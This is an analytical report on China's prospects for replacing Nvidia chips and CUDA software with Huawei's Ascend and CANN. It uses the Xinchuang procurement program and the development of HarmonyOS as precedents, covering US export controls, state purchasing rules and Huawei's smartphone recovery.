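# Xinchuang and HarmonyOS as precedents for replacing Nvidia in China

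## What China would have to replace

Most AI developers train and run their models on chips from the American company Nvidia, which they program using CUDA, its proprietary platform. Nvidia accounts for as much as two thirds of the world's installed AI computing capacity, according to *Stack battles* (García-Herrero and Martens, 2026). Chinese developers also rely on Nvidia's chips and CUDA. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, trained its R1 model on Nvidia chips. But since October 2022 the US government has restricted which AI chips Nvidia may sell to China, and more recently the Chinese government has held back imports of chips that the US was willing to allow.

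The main domestic alternative comes from Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, phones and chips. Its Ascend AI chips compete with Nvidia's, and its CANN software competes with CUDA. Two earlier substitutions offer some evidence on whether China can run its AI on domestic products like these. Xinchuang, a Chinese abbreviation for "IT application innovation", is the program to replace foreign computer hardware and software in government bodies and state firms. HarmonyOS is the operating system Huawei built as US sanctions cut it off from Google's software. Both had to move users off American products that came with a huge stock of existing software, and CUDA's own stock is a large part of what makes it hard to replace.

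### Three meanings of "replace"

The answer depends a lot on what counts as replacing Nvidia.

State-sector replacement means that government bodies and state-owned firms buy domestic products instead of foreign ones. The government controls these buyers and can order them to switch, as Xinchuang's purchasing rules do. Success in the state sector is therefore weak evidence of what a private company would buy if it were free to choose.

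Market replacement means domestic products take over sales across China, including sales to private companies such as ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. Replacement in this sense is far along. García-Herrero and Martens write that Nvidia has largely conceded the Chinese AI chip market to Huawei.

Capacity replacement means domestic chips give Chinese developers about as much computing capacity as the world's leading AI companies have. The usual unit of capacity is the H100-equivalent, which is the on-paper performance of one Nvidia H100 chip.

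Market replacement can be nearly complete while capacity replacement is still far off. Suppose Chinese companies install one million H100-equivalents in a year, 900,000 of them domestic, while American companies install ten million. Domestic suppliers would then hold 90% of the Chinese market, but the chips they supplied would equal only 9% of the American total. Export controls widen this gap because if Nvidia stops selling in China, Huawei's market share rises even if Huawei makes no more chips than before.

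### From a line of PyTorch to the chip

CUDA is several layers of software, some much harder to replace than others. The easiest way to see them is to follow one operation down to the hardware.

Most of the arithmetic in a large language model is matrix multiplication. To multiply two matrices, a developer writes a line of Python such as `torch.matmul(a, b)`, using PyTorch, the most widely used open-source framework for building and training AI models. The developer normally doesn't see the steps that follow. A PyTorch component called the dispatcher checks which device holds the matrices. If they are in an Nvidia chip's memory, the dispatcher sends the call to PyTorch's CUDA code. That code calls a library of linear algebra routines, by default Nvidia's cuBLAS, according to PyTorch's documentation. cuBLAS picks a kernel, a small program that runs on the chip, to suit the size and number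 format of the matrices. According to NVIDIA's *CUBLAS Library*, cuBLAS is built on the CUDA runtime, the layer that manages memory and launches kernels. Below the runtime, a driver passes the commands to the hardware.

The line of Python can stay the same on an Ascend chip. The developer loads torch_npu, Huawei's plug-in for PyTorch, and places the matrices on the Ascend device. (NPU stands for neural processing unit. Huawei now calls the plug-in TorchNPU, according to Ascend's *TorchNPU* page, but the older name is still common.) torch_npu registers its kernels with PyTorch's dispatcher through PrivateUse1, a slot PyTorch reserves for outside chip makers. It maps each PyTorch operator onto a CANN kernel, as Yu (2026) explains in *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*. The kernel for matrix multiplication comes from aclNN, which *Adaptive Matrix Multiplication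 for Dynamic Shapes on Ascend NPUs* (2026) identifies as the vendor's library for that operation. CANN's runtime launches the kernel, and Huawei's driver hands it to the chip. A "cube" unit on the chip multiplies matrices, while a separate "vector" unit does element-by-element work such as additions. Huawei's Bisheng compiler produces the machine code for both units, according to *Ascend to Science* (2026).

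Matrix multiplication is the easy case, since every chip maker supports it. But PyTorch has more than 3,500 built-in operators, counting variants. Its documentation advises makers of new chips to start with the essential ones and use a fallback for the rest, which typically means running them slowly on the computer's ordinary processor. PyTorch support is therefore a matter of degree, because a model may run on a chip even if some of its operations are very inefficient.

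*MindVL* (2025), a paper on training models with Ascend chips, matches Huawei's components to Nvidia's layer by layer. The table adds the frameworks and chips to the paper's list.

| Layer | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | PyTorch | PyTorch through torch_npu, or MindSpore |
| Tuned operations | cuBLAS, cuDNN | aclNN |
| Communication between chips | NCCL | HCCL |
| Templates for writing kernels | CUTLASS | Ascend C, high-level interface |
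| Language for writing kernels | CUDA C | Ascend C, low-level interface |
| Runtime and driver | CUDA runtime, Nvidia driver | CANN runtime, Ascend driver |
| Chip | H100, H200 | Ascend 910B, 910C |

Huawei therefore has a counterpart at every level, but the table does not show how well each one works. Huawei's own paper, *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), calls moving existing work to Ascend "almost friction-free", whereas Yu had to patch Huawei's software in twelve places to get two demanding models running.

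MindSpore, in the top row, is Huawei's own framework, at the same level as PyTorch. It connects to CANN without an adapter, but developers must move their model code to a less familiar framework. China may not need this layer, because PyTorch is open source and Huawei has been a premier member of its governing foundation since October 2023, with a seat on the board. CUDA, by contrast, works only with Nvidia's chips. MindSpore looks more like a fallback and a way to get better performance out of Ascend than a strict requirement for switching away from Nvidia.

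ONNX, the Open Neural Network Exchange, offers a way around part of the problem. Meta and Microsoft created it in 2017 as an open file format for finished models. A company can train a model in PyTorch on Nvidia chips, export it as an ONNX file, and run it on Ascend chips through Huawei's extension to the ONNX software. McMahon's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* points out that some PyTorch operations don't export cleanly and need rewriting. The larger limitation is that ONNX helps with running a finished model (inference), while training still happens on Nvidia hardware.

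### Why developers stay with CUDA

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 and has been tuning the libraries built on it since then. One of them, cuDNN, supplies fast versions of the standard operations in neural networks, so a developer can get most of a chip's performance without knowing how the chip works. A developer who leaves CUDA has to replace these libraries with less mature equivalents, where they exist.

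Any code written below the level of PyTorch also needs rewriting, and translating it line by line doesn't work well because the two kinds of chip need differently structured programs. A CUDA programmer describes what many small threads should do, and the hardware handles much of the scheduling. *AgenticCANN* (2026) explains that an Ascend programmer divides the data by hand into tiles that fit a small on-chip buffer. The programmer also sets up queues so that one tile loads while the chip computes on another, and adds explicit instructions to synchronize the stages.

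Programmers have to rework the kernels for Ascend with each new family of models. *CANN Bench* (2026) notes that each family brings new variants of attention (the operation that relates words in a text to one another) and new ways of routing work between parts of the model. If researchers keep designing new models on Nvidia hardware first, Ascend's programmers will always have a backlog.

This barrier may well be shrinking, though. AI agents can now write, compile and tune kernels from start to finish, as *CANN Bench* describes, and they reduce the labour of rewriting large amounts of code. *AgenticCANN* describes the available example code as abundant for CUDA but extremely scarce for Ascend C, so agents have less to learn from on Ascend. Huawei could probably reduce this handicap by publishing more code and running more automated tests.

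How much of this matters depends on the developer. García-Herrero and Martens argue that torch_npu reduces the biggest obstacle to switching, because most developers work in PyTorch and don't write CUDA code directly. This seems right for a company that runs a popular open model that Huawei's engineers have already adapted. A lab that designs its own models and writes its own kernels gets much less help from the plug-in. Even ordinary PyTorch users face some risk, because torch_npu lives outside PyTorch's main code. According to McMahon, a Huawei engineer told a 2024 developers' meeting that PyTorch's maintainers don't automatically test their changes against outside devices, so an update can break support for them.

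China would also have to replace the CUDA developer community, in which someone who hits an obscure error can usually find a person who has already solved it. When McMahon compared the two companies' developer forums in 2025, Nvidia's had several discussions from the preceding days, while the latest posts on Huawei's CANN pages were months old. People have little reason to post on a forum without answers, so low activity discourages further activity.

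The same circular problem affects the whole market, because developers won't write software for a chip that few customers own, and customers won't buy a chip that lacks software. Nvidia faced this problem in 2007. It solved it by making CUDA free, having it run on the gaming cards that millions of people already owned, and sending engineers to help scientists move their programs to CUDA. Huawei has copied some of these methods. It has placed engineers with customers such as Baidu and Tencent, and in August 2025 it announced that it would make CANN open source.

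Huawei has no equivalent of the gaming cards, but it has many customers who can't easily buy Nvidia's best products. US export controls, Chinese subsidies and Chinese purchasing preferences together create what García-Herrero and Martens call a captive market. Captive customers can break the circle because they buy the chips before the software is good and then have a strong interest in fixing it. This is the main reason to look at Xinchuang and HarmonyOS. In both, buyers or developers moved to a Chinese product partly because the alternative had become unavailable or forbidden.

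### US controls from 2019 to 2026

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, which meant that companies needed a licence to export US goods and technology to it. Google then stopped supplying its apps and services for new Huawei phones. Huawei could still order chips from foreign factories for another year. In May and August 2020 the department extended the licence requirement to chips that foreign factories made for Huawei with American equipment or software. The rule applied to TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that had produced Huawei's most advanced chips.

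CANN is older than these measures. Huawei presented it in October 2018, together with MindSpore and its first Ascend chips, about seven months before the listing. McMahon dates it more cautiously, to 2019 at the latest. So CANN was not purely a response to sanctions. Huawei already wanted to sell AI chips, which need this kind of software. The sanctions made the project far more urgent and gave it customers it might not otherwise have won.

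Early measures targeted one company, but in October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used performance limits to restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China as a whole. Nvidia responded with slower versions for Chinese customers, including the H800, on which DeepSeek has run its models. BIS tightened the limits a year later, and Nvidia brought out the weaker H20. The Trump administration halted H20 exports too in April 2025, then reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

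In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 is much stronger than the H20, matching the H100 in raw computing performance and exceeding it in memory. BIS began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026, and the US government approved sales to ten Chinese companies. In July a Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

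By then Beijing was a large part of the explanation. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that China had approved first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but that most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 chips had to stay outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping them but gave no reason. *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (The Express Tribune, 2026) adds that around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Chinese companies could have used those chips, which amount to roughly 600,000 H100-equivalents. At least part of China's current shortage is therefore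 a choice by its own government, which seems willing to give up computing capacity now to build up domestic suppliers.

Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia computing from data centres abroad, which a BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now restricts. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide companies headquartered in China with computing above a set threshold. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s, a small cluster for a leading AI lab. Data centres already above it have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American companies. ABC News' *Trump administration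 moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that the administration considers the risk of chips reaching unauthorised users higher than normal in these five countries.

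## How Xinchuang replaces foreign technology

Xinchuang works mainly through purchasing. State test centres check Chinese products and publish a list of the ones that pass, and the government tells the bodies it controls to buy from that list. Foreign companies can still sell to most other customers.

Xinchuang's central body, the Information Technology Application Innovation Working Committee, dates from 2016, three years before the US put Huawei on the Entity List. The committee helps set industry standards, trains staff and vets suppliers for sensitive sectors such as banking and government data centres, the Taipei Times reported in 2021. US sanctions then sped up the work, and the research firm iResearch called them the "direct catalyst" for building the industry. By late 2021 the committee had invited about 1,800 suppliers to join, up from 1,160 members in July 2020.

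Companies more than 25% foreign-owned could not join, which ruled out Intel and Microsoft. Alibaba and Tencent got around the limit by applying through subsidiaries incorporated in China. The limit did not restrict where a supplier's technology came from, and many Xinchuang products are based on foreign designs.

### Testing and the secure and reliable list

The committee worked largely in secret, but in 2023 the government moved to a public test. The China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center issued a testing guide on 28 July and the first edition of its results, the secure and reliable list, on 26 December (Yan, Fu and Huang of Ping An Securities, *Government Purchasing Standards for Hardware and Software Take Effect*, 2023). That edition covered processors, operating systems and databases. Each result is valid for three years, so the earliest expire on 26 December 2026. Fortune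 (2024) noted that the processor list included Huawei's chip design subsidiary HiSilicon and the state-backed company Phytium, but no foreign supplier.

The obligation to buy comes from purchasing standards that the finance and industry ministries released on the same day as the list, not from the list itself. The standards cover desktops, laptops, servers, workstations, operating systems and databases.

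### How a ministry buys an office PC

Under the finance and industry ministries' *Notice on the Government Procurement Standard for Desktop Computers* (2023), all party and government bodies from township level upwards, and the public institutions that support them, must ask for a processor and an operating system that have passed the tests when they buy desktops. Other public buyers may leave this requirement out.

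The ministry then chooses from the seven configurations in *Configuration Standard for Bulk Purchasing of Desktop Computers by Central State Organs* (2024). Six have Chinese processors and one has an Intel or AMD processor. The table lists them with the origins of each processor, which Xie (2026) describes in *CPU self-sufficiency*, written for the consultancy Sinolytics.

| Processor | Instruction set | Minimum memory | Minimum solid-state storage | Operating system |
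|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loongson | LoongArch (Chinese) | 8 GB | 256 GB | Kylin, UOS or another tested system |
| Sunway | SW64 (Chinese) | 8 GB | 256 GB | Same |
| Phytium | Arm | 8 GB | 256 GB | Same |
| Huawei Kunpeng | Arm | 8 GB | 256 GB | Same |
| Hygon | x86, through a joint venture with AMD | 8 GB | 256 GB | Same |
| Zhaoxin | x86, through a joint venture with VIA | 8 GB | 256 GB | Same |
| Intel or AMD | x86 | 16 GB | 512 GB | A special edition of Windows 10 |

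All seven configurations have the same price cap of 5,000 yuan, or about $700, but the Intel or AMD machine must have at least twice the memory and solid-state storage of the Chinese ones. This suggests that Chinese PCs cost more for similar hardware, although actual prices may be below the cap. Part of the difference may come from graphics, since four of the six Chinese configurations need a separate graphics card.

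The ministry can still choose the Intel or AMD machine, but extra management rules make it harder to buy. According to Verdict's summary of a March 2024 Financial Times report, the ministry must register the purchase and explain it.

Suppliers then bid, and need only promise in writing that the PC meets the requirements. The ministry cannot test machines or demand test reports until delivery. This keeps bidding cheap, but a buyer may find out late that a product falls short.

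A tender from the Pudong New Area People's Court in Shanghai is an example of the work a supplier must do beyond selling the computers. The court wanted 300 Xinchuang desktops, half for its private network and half for the internet, and the two groups were to use different brands of processor. The supplier had 30 days to deliver and install them. It also had to adapt the court's business software, train judges and technicians, and station two engineers at the court for a year. The court would accept the machines only if its printers, scanners, courtroom recorders and archive equipment worked with them.

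These terms are much more demanding than those for ordinary PCs, though courts have unusual security needs. When Shanghai's Qingpu district sought 1,095 Windows machines for its schools in 2026, *2026 School Computer Room Desktop Purchase Requirements* asked for at least one maintenance visit per school term. The court seems to have expected compatibility problems and made the supplier responsible for fixing them, and the supplier's price presumably reflects this. The terms don't prove that anything went wrong.

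### From party offices to state firms

Officials call the order of adoption "2+8+N". The 2 is the party and the government, and the 8 is the key industries in which state firms are prominent, usually listed as finance, telecoms, electricity, oil, transport, aerospace, education and health care. N is everyone else. DIGITIMES's *China domestic CPU development* (2024) describes this last stage as promotion to private companies and consumers.

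The government has less control at each successive stage. Party and government offices must follow a published rule. It is harder to establish exactly what the government has told state firms to do, and no rule applies to households buying laptops.

Much of the uncertainty concerns Document 79, which the agency overseeing state-owned firms issued in 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that the document requires state firms in strategic sectors to replace all their foreign IT software by 2027, a drive informally called "Delete A", for "delete America". CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated the public version as *Notice on the Initiative to Launch Value Creation Benchmarking Against World-Class Enterprises*. But that version is about making state firms more efficient and innovative, and contains nothing about removing foreign software.

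The two may differ because the document has an unpublished part, because the order reached firms through another channel, or because the newspaper's sources attributed it to the wrong document. The 2027 deadline doesn't depend on which explanation is right. It also appears in Verdict's summary of the Financial Times report, which describes state firms moving to domestic suppliers by 2027 and reporting their progress every quarter. It seems reasonable to believe that state firms are working towards a 2027 target, but to treat the claim that Document 79 orders them to remove *all* foreign software as unconfirmed.

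### What the program has achieved

Xinchuang's clearest results are in processors. Xie reports that Chinese processors made up 61% of public-sector desktop purchases in 2025, but only about 20% of China's overall processor market.

The gap between these numbers shows how much the program depends on compulsion. For illustration, if public buyers made up a fifth of the market, and Chinese processors had 61% of that fifth and 20% of the total, their share among all other buyers would be only about 10%. The real figure could be quite different, because the 61% covers desktops while the 20% covers processors of every kind. Still, Chinese processors have clearly done much worse with customers who are free to choose.

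Even 61% is modest for a program with this much official backing. Two years after the purchasing rule took effect, nearly four in ten new public-sector desktops still had foreign processors. The 61% also covers only one year's purchases, and most machines in use are older. If public bodies keep their PCs for six years, the warranty period the Pudong court asked for, they replace about a sixth of them each year. With 61% of the new ones Chinese, only about a tenth of all their PCs become Chinese annually.

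Exemptions explain part of the shortfall. Education is one of the eight key industries, yet the Qingpu tender required Windows 10 Professional or above. In 2026, Shanghai's government purchasing platform listed a desktop with an Intel Core i5 and Windows 11 for 5,220 yuan.

Local officials don't always apply the rules coherently either. In March 2026 Jilin province's public resources trading centre organised a bulk purchase of desktops for provincial bodies. The specification required a processor that had passed the tests, but also an Intel B660 chipset or better. That chipset works only with Intel processors, none of which are on the list. Someone may have added the new requirement to an old template.

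Results for software are less clear. A government office that follows the desktop rule gets a tested operating system along with its tested processor, so Kylin and UOS have probably spread at about the same pace as Chinese processors in those offices. Databases have been on the secure and reliable list since the first edition, but the vendor of an approved database still has to persuade organisations to switch from one that their records and programs depend on.

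State firms have made some progress in replacing foreign business software. China Daily's *Huawei's ERP system gains traction with SOEs, rivaling Oracle and SAP* (2025) reports that several now use Huawei's MetaERP, which handles tasks from accounting to supply chains. The report is decent evidence that some firms have switched, but weak evidence of how well the switch went, because China Daily is a state newspaper and the report relies on unnamed sources.

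Progress towards 2027 is therefore hard to judge. The industry ministry has a public target of replacing or upgrading about 2 million sets of industrial software by that year. Yangcheng Evening News's *Chinese industrial software powers next-generation hardware innovation* (2026) repeated the target in July but gave individual success stories instead of a running total. At one factory in Guangdong, for example, simulations that used to take more than 20 hours now take three or four with Chinese tools. The target is also loose, because upgrading a program that is already Chinese could count towards it.

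Xinchuang will probably advance faster in servers than in office PCs because, according to Verdict, servers run a narrower range of software. An office PC has to work with years of accumulated documents, printers and specialist programs, while a server may do only one job. AI chips are more like servers in this respect, so judging their prospects by the slow progress in office PCs is somewhat too pessimistic.

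### Foreign designs inside Chinese products

The Pudong court's tender ruled out foreign architectures, chips and BIOS (the software that starts a computer). Read literally, the ban on foreign architectures would leave only Loongson and Sunway on the ministry's list, because Phytium and Kunpeng use Arm's instruction set, and Hygon and Zhaoxin use x86, the instruction set of Intel and AMD. The Kylin and UOS operating systems are versions of Linux, which programmers around the world develop. In practice, a product counts as domestic if a Chinese company controls it and it passes the tests.

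Borrowed designs help a lot if China mainly wants to stop foreign suppliers from cutting off its government offices. Anyone can keep using open-source code, and a company that has already licensed a processor design may be able to keep making chips based on it, though the design's owner can refuse to license the next generation. If China wants full technological independence, only designs like Loongson's and Sunway's come close.

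Buyers have favoured the borrowed designs. Xie names Kunpeng and Hygon as the front-runners and attributes their lead to stronger performance and more mature software. So even in a protected market, products that could use existing software beat the most thoroughly Chinese ones. This is a discouraging precedent for Ascend, which can't directly use existing CUDA code.

Xinchuang has also split its own market among several processor families. *Government Procurement Requirement Standard for Operating Systems* (2023) calls for desktop systems that support five: Arm, LoongArch, MIPS, SW64 and x86. A company selling a specialist program to government offices may have to build and test it for several of these, where one Windows version used to be enough. The government could have avoided this by choosing a single winner early on. Keeping several suppliers in business protects it if one fails or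 loses access to a foreign design, but software makers bear much of the cost.

### The extension to AI chips

Until late 2025, Xinchuang mostly covered ordinary processors, operating systems and databases. The government then extended it to AI chips through three measures in about six months.

*China's AI Chip Industry Takes Root* cites a November 2025 Reuters report of a directive requiring all new data centres with state funding to use domestic chips. The directive applies only to state-funded projects, so the article overstates it by presenting it as a ban on American chips. A private company building with its own money can still choose its chips, though the government tries to influence that decision. The same article describes energy subsidies of up to 50% for companies that buy domestic chips, which use more electricity than Nvidia's.

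In December 2025, the industry ministry put AI chips from Huawei, Cambricon and other Chinese companies on an approved purchasing list, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Adds Huawei, Cambricon AI Chips to Procurement List*, which cites the Financial Times. The ministry did not publish the list, but several agencies and state firms had received it, and it was their first formal written guidance of this kind. The list predated President Trump's announcement that he would allow H200 sales, so Beijing had begun steering state buyers towards domestic chips before Nvidia's better product became available again.

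The third measure extended the secure and reliable list. On 26 May 2026 the two national test centres certified nine chips for training and running AI models, the first time such chips had their own category. DIGITIMES's *China clears 9 domestic AI chips for state procurement* (2026) lists two from Huawei (the Ascend 310 and Ascend 910), two from Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, and one each from Biren, Hygon, Iluvatar CoreX, MetaX and Moore Threads.

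Several well-known companies were missing from the May list, including Cambricon, Enflame and Baidu's chip unit, Kunlunxin (Li, 2026, *China Debuts First AI Chip Security List, Naming Huawei and Alibaba*). They may have chosen not to submit their chips, so their absence doesn't mean the chips failed. Tom's Hardware's *China adds homegrown AI chips to 'secure and reliable' procurement list* cites an anonymous source who told the South China Morning Post that submission is optional. Cambricon probably hasn't been shut out of state purchasing, because it was already on the December list, which is a separate approval.

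Certification gives a vendor access to customers. Tom's Hardware describes the results as a de facto catalogue for government agencies and central state firms. An official who buys from a catalogue has less to explain if a product fails. Each result is valid for three years, so a vendor can also plan around that demand.

But being on the list does not guarantee a company any orders. Seven companies now compete for the same state buyers, and the certificate does little to help those buyers choose. All nine chips received Level I, including both the Ascend 910, which can train large models, and the much smaller Ascend 310. Buyers who care about speed have to test the chips on their own models.

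Certifying a chip also doesn't create the missing software or factory capacity. Each vendor still has to make its chip work well with PyTorch, and kernels tuned for Ascend have to be rewritten for chips from Moore Threads or Biren. The fragmentation that Xinchuang produced in office PCs could easily recur in AI chips, with Chinese engineers dividing their effort among several rivals to CUDA. ByteDance and Tencent aren't bound by certification either, and can still compare a certified chip with whatever Nvidia hardware the two governments let them have.

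## How Huawei built HarmonyOS

Huawei could not tell phone buyers or app makers what to use, as the Chinese government could tell its own offices what to buy. It therefore kept its phones compatible with Android apps until it had an operating system and enough apps to do without them. That took until October 2024, more than five years after the US put the company on the Entity List.

### Backup plans before 2019

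Huawei had been preparing for a cut-off since 2010. After several of its attempts to buy foreign companies failed, it adopted an "escape plan" to develop its own versions of seven basic technologies, including chips, databases and operating systems. *Engineering ecological analysis of rise of Huawei's HarmonyOS and its implications* (Wang, Lyu and Fu, 2025) traces what followed, partly from fieldwork at the company. The paper is openly admiring, but also frank about how long Huawei depended on Android.

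Huawei started with modest projects. It began a system for televisions in 2013, another for small connected devices in 2014, and a third in 2015 to replace or improve parts of Android. In 2016 it started work on a kernel, the core of an operating system, which divides the processor and memory among programs. In late 2018 it began a project to gradually turn EMUI, its customised version of Android, into a system that could run both Android apps and a new kind of app.

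Huawei therefore had many of the parts when Google withdrew its services in May 2019, but no finished replacement for Android. It released HarmonyOS that August. Wang and colleagues write that this first version could run on phones but wasn't suited to replacing Android right away.

Losing Google's services hurt Huawei far more abroad than in China. *Backfire*, a report by the American think tank ITIF, points out that Huawei's phones in China had always used the open-source part of Android without those services, because China blocks them. Buyers in Europe or Latin America were used to Google's app store and expected a new phone to have it. Huawei built substitutes, but Wang and colleagues concede that these didn't solve the underlying problem.

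### What Android compatibility bought

Huawei brought HarmonyOS to phones in June 2021, with version 2. It contained two frameworks, which are layers of ready-made functions that apps use to draw a screen or play a sound. Android apps used the open-source Android framework, while new apps could use Huawei's. People who updated older Huawei phones kept their banking apps, games and messages, and may hardly have noticed the change. By October 2021, HarmonyOS was running on more than 150 million devices of all kinds.

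Critics described HarmonyOS as Android in a new shell. Wang and colleagues accept that early versions used a lot of Android code, but they see this as a necessary stage because a new system without apps would have attracted no users. This seems right. Android compatibility also gave Huawei time to build its own kernel, programming language, developer tools and app store while customers kept using their existing apps.

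Huawei used the same approach inside the kernel, which it calls HongMeng. *Microkernel Goes General* (Chen, Miao et al., 2024), a paper mostly by Huawei engineers, explains that they made HongMeng compatible with Linux, the kernel inside Android. A big reason was drivers, the programs that operate a device's camera, screen and other parts. A router needs fewer than 20, but a phone or car needs more than 700, and the engineers estimated that rewriting them would take over 5,000 person-years. So they built a container that imitates Linux closely enough for Linux drivers to run inside it unmodified. Apps on phones started 17% faster than under Linux.

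Huawei controls HarmonyOS 5 and later without having invented all of it, as with Xinchuang's Arm-based processors. Xinhua's *Huawei's homegrown HarmonyOS tops 100 million devices* (2026) gives the usual description, that Huawei developed the kernel and programming language without using the Linux kernel or Android's open-source code. The core of the kernel, HongMeng, is Huawei's own, but as of 2024 it relied on Linux drivers that Huawei would have struggled to replace. The programming language, ArkTS, builds on TypeScript, which Microsoft created.

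People inside Huawei argued fiercely over whether to give up Android apps, and the company only decided to do it in early 2022. Its developers then needed more than two years to finish the new system, and other companies needed time to rewrite their apps. In August 2023 Huawei announced a plan to spend 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) over three years on technical help, promotion and subsidies for them.

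About 5,000 apps took up roughly 99% of the time ordinary users spent on their phones, so Huawei concentrated on those and didn't need to match the million or more in Google's and Apple's stores. By June 2024 its store had native versions of more than 1,500 of the 5,000, and Huawei said work on all the others had begun. HarmonyOS 5, which Huawei first called HarmonyOS NEXT, launched that October and no longer ran Android apps.

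### Rewriting WeChat

WeChat was probably the app whose loss would have hurt Huawei most. Hundreds of millions of people in China rely on it every day for messages, payments and games. On 21 March 2024, its maker, Tencent, assigned a team to move it to HarmonyOS, according to *WeChat employees*, a translated account by a Tencent employee who watched the project up close.

Moving an app to HarmonyOS 5 means rebuilding its screens, navigation, data access and links to the phone's services in ArkTS. For WeChat, Tencent reused Alita Core, a shared base of the app's most fundamental functions that it had already built so that WeChat could run on many kinds of device, and rewrote what sat on top. TechNode's *WeChat HarmonyOS version arrives on Huawei AppGallery* (2025) relays the team's slightly exaggerated statement that it developed the new version from scratch.

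The Tencent employee describes learning ArkTS as one of the easier parts of the work. It was harder to keep payments, video and mini-programs (small apps that run inside WeChat) working reliably on an operating system that was still changing. In June 2024 WeChat began crashing on a new test version of HarmonyOS, although the same code had worked on Android and iOS. Tencent and Huawei engineers took more than a week to find the cause, which was in one of the system's low-level functions.

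A test version of WeChat for HarmonyOS appeared in October 2024 with messaging, calls and QR-code payments. The full release followed on 9 January 2025, less than ten months after the team started. Tencent had assigned about as many people to it as to the iPhone or Android version, and expected to keep them there for years because every new WeChat feature now has to work on a third system.

*Huawei, Tencent near deal to exclude WeChat from revenue sharing* (Li, 2024) reported in June 2024 that Huawei was about to promise not to take any cut of transactions inside WeChat, and that Tencent would maintain and update the app in return. This was a large concession, because Huawei was discussing a fee of about 20% with game developers at the time. But Tencent had assigned its team three months earlier, so it had apparently decided before the terms were final that it wanted to be on HarmonyOS. Huawei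 then accounted for about one in six phones sold in China, and Tencent had little reason to abandon those customers.

Smaller developers have less bargaining power. They have to do a similar rewrite for fewer users, and The Bamboo Works' *Huawei's Harmony OS faces uphill road* notes that those who sell apps must also pay Huawei a commission.

AI has started to reduce the work of rewriting apps for HarmonyOS. *Cross-Platform Application Migration to HarmonyOS* (Biçici, Kaygusuz and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Huawei's research centre in Turkey that reads an Android or iPhone app's code and generates a HarmonyOS version. It converted NetNewsWire, an iPhone news reader with about 118,000 lines of code, in 18 hours. The new app had 96% of the original's screens but passed only 54% of the feature checks, counting important features that the tool couldn't test as failures. Across twelve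 runs on six apps, the share of checks passed ranged from 4% to 63%. Developers would still have a lot to test and repair, but they would have much less code to write.

### The collapse in phone sales and the return of chips

Huawei lost most of its smartphone sales in the years in between. Its share of world shipments fell from 20% in 2019 to almost zero, and had recovered to only 4% by December 2024, according to ITIF. Its share of sales in China fell from 38% in 2020 to about 5% in 2021.

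Huawei's fall in China was partly due to the sale of its budget brand, Honor, in late 2020. Huawei sold it for about $15 billion to a group of private and state-backed investors, so that Honor could keep buying foreign chips. Huawei and Honor together averaged 29% of the Chinese market from 2022 to 2024. But Honor's customers after the sale did not add to HarmonyOS's user base, because Honor's phones run Android.

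The rest of the fall was mainly due to a shortage of chips. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon supplied 16% of the world's smartphone processors in the second quarter of 2020. After the US cut off Huawei's access to TSMC, the company relied on stockpiled chips, and HiSilicon's share was zero by the second quarter of 2022. The US allowed Qualcomm to sell Huawei some 4G chips, but by then rivals were selling 5G phones.

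In August 2023 Huawei launched the Mate 60, a phone with the company's own new chip, the Kirin 9000s. The table shows Counterpoint Research's (2026) figures for Huawei's share of Chinese smartphone shipments before and after the launch.

| Quarter | Huawei's share in China | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2022 | 9% | Huawei had almost no phone chips of its own |
| Q4 2023 | 17% | First full quarter of Mate 60 sales |
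| Q3 2024 | 18% | Last quarter before HarmonyOS 5 |
| Q4 2025 | 14% | HarmonyOS 5 a year old; flagship phone launched late |
| Q2 2026 | 23% | 5G Kirin chips back in Huawei's cheaper Enjoy phones |
| Q3 2026 | 21% | Rising memory prices hurt most rivals |

The timing of Huawei's recovery is strong evidence that chips mattered more than the operating system. Huawei already had HarmonyOS on its phones in 2021 and 2022, when its sales were at their worst. Its market share nearly doubled in the year the new chip arrived, while its phones still ran Android apps. The Android-free version of HarmonyOS came later, so it can't explain the recovery.

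Dropping Android may have set Huawei back for a while. Counterpoint Research attributed its weak third quarter of 2025 largely to the limited range of apps for the new system. The strong growth in 2026 also had causes besides software. Counterpoint links it to the 5G chips in cheaper phones and to Huawei's use of local component suppliers, which partly protected it from a worldwide rise in memory prices. IDC's *Rising Component Costs Push Smartphone Prices Higher* (2026) found that Huawei's shipments in China grew 17% in the third quarter while the market shrank 15%. Still, buyers who found the new system unusable would not have bought Huawei phones at any price, so the range of apps must have improved a good deal since 2025.

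### Sorting out the user numbers

Published figures for HarmonyOS differ by more than a factor of ten because they count different things.

| Figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | May 2025 | Devices in the whole HarmonyOS ecosystem, whatever the version |
| 1.35 billion | August 2026 | Devices in the OpenHarmony ecosystem |
| 100 million | November 2026 | Phones, tablets and computers with HarmonyOS 5, 6 or 7 |
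| 460,000 | November 2026 | "Applications and services" |
| 100,000 | August 2026 | Native HarmonyOS apps |
| 12 million | November 2026 | Registered developers |

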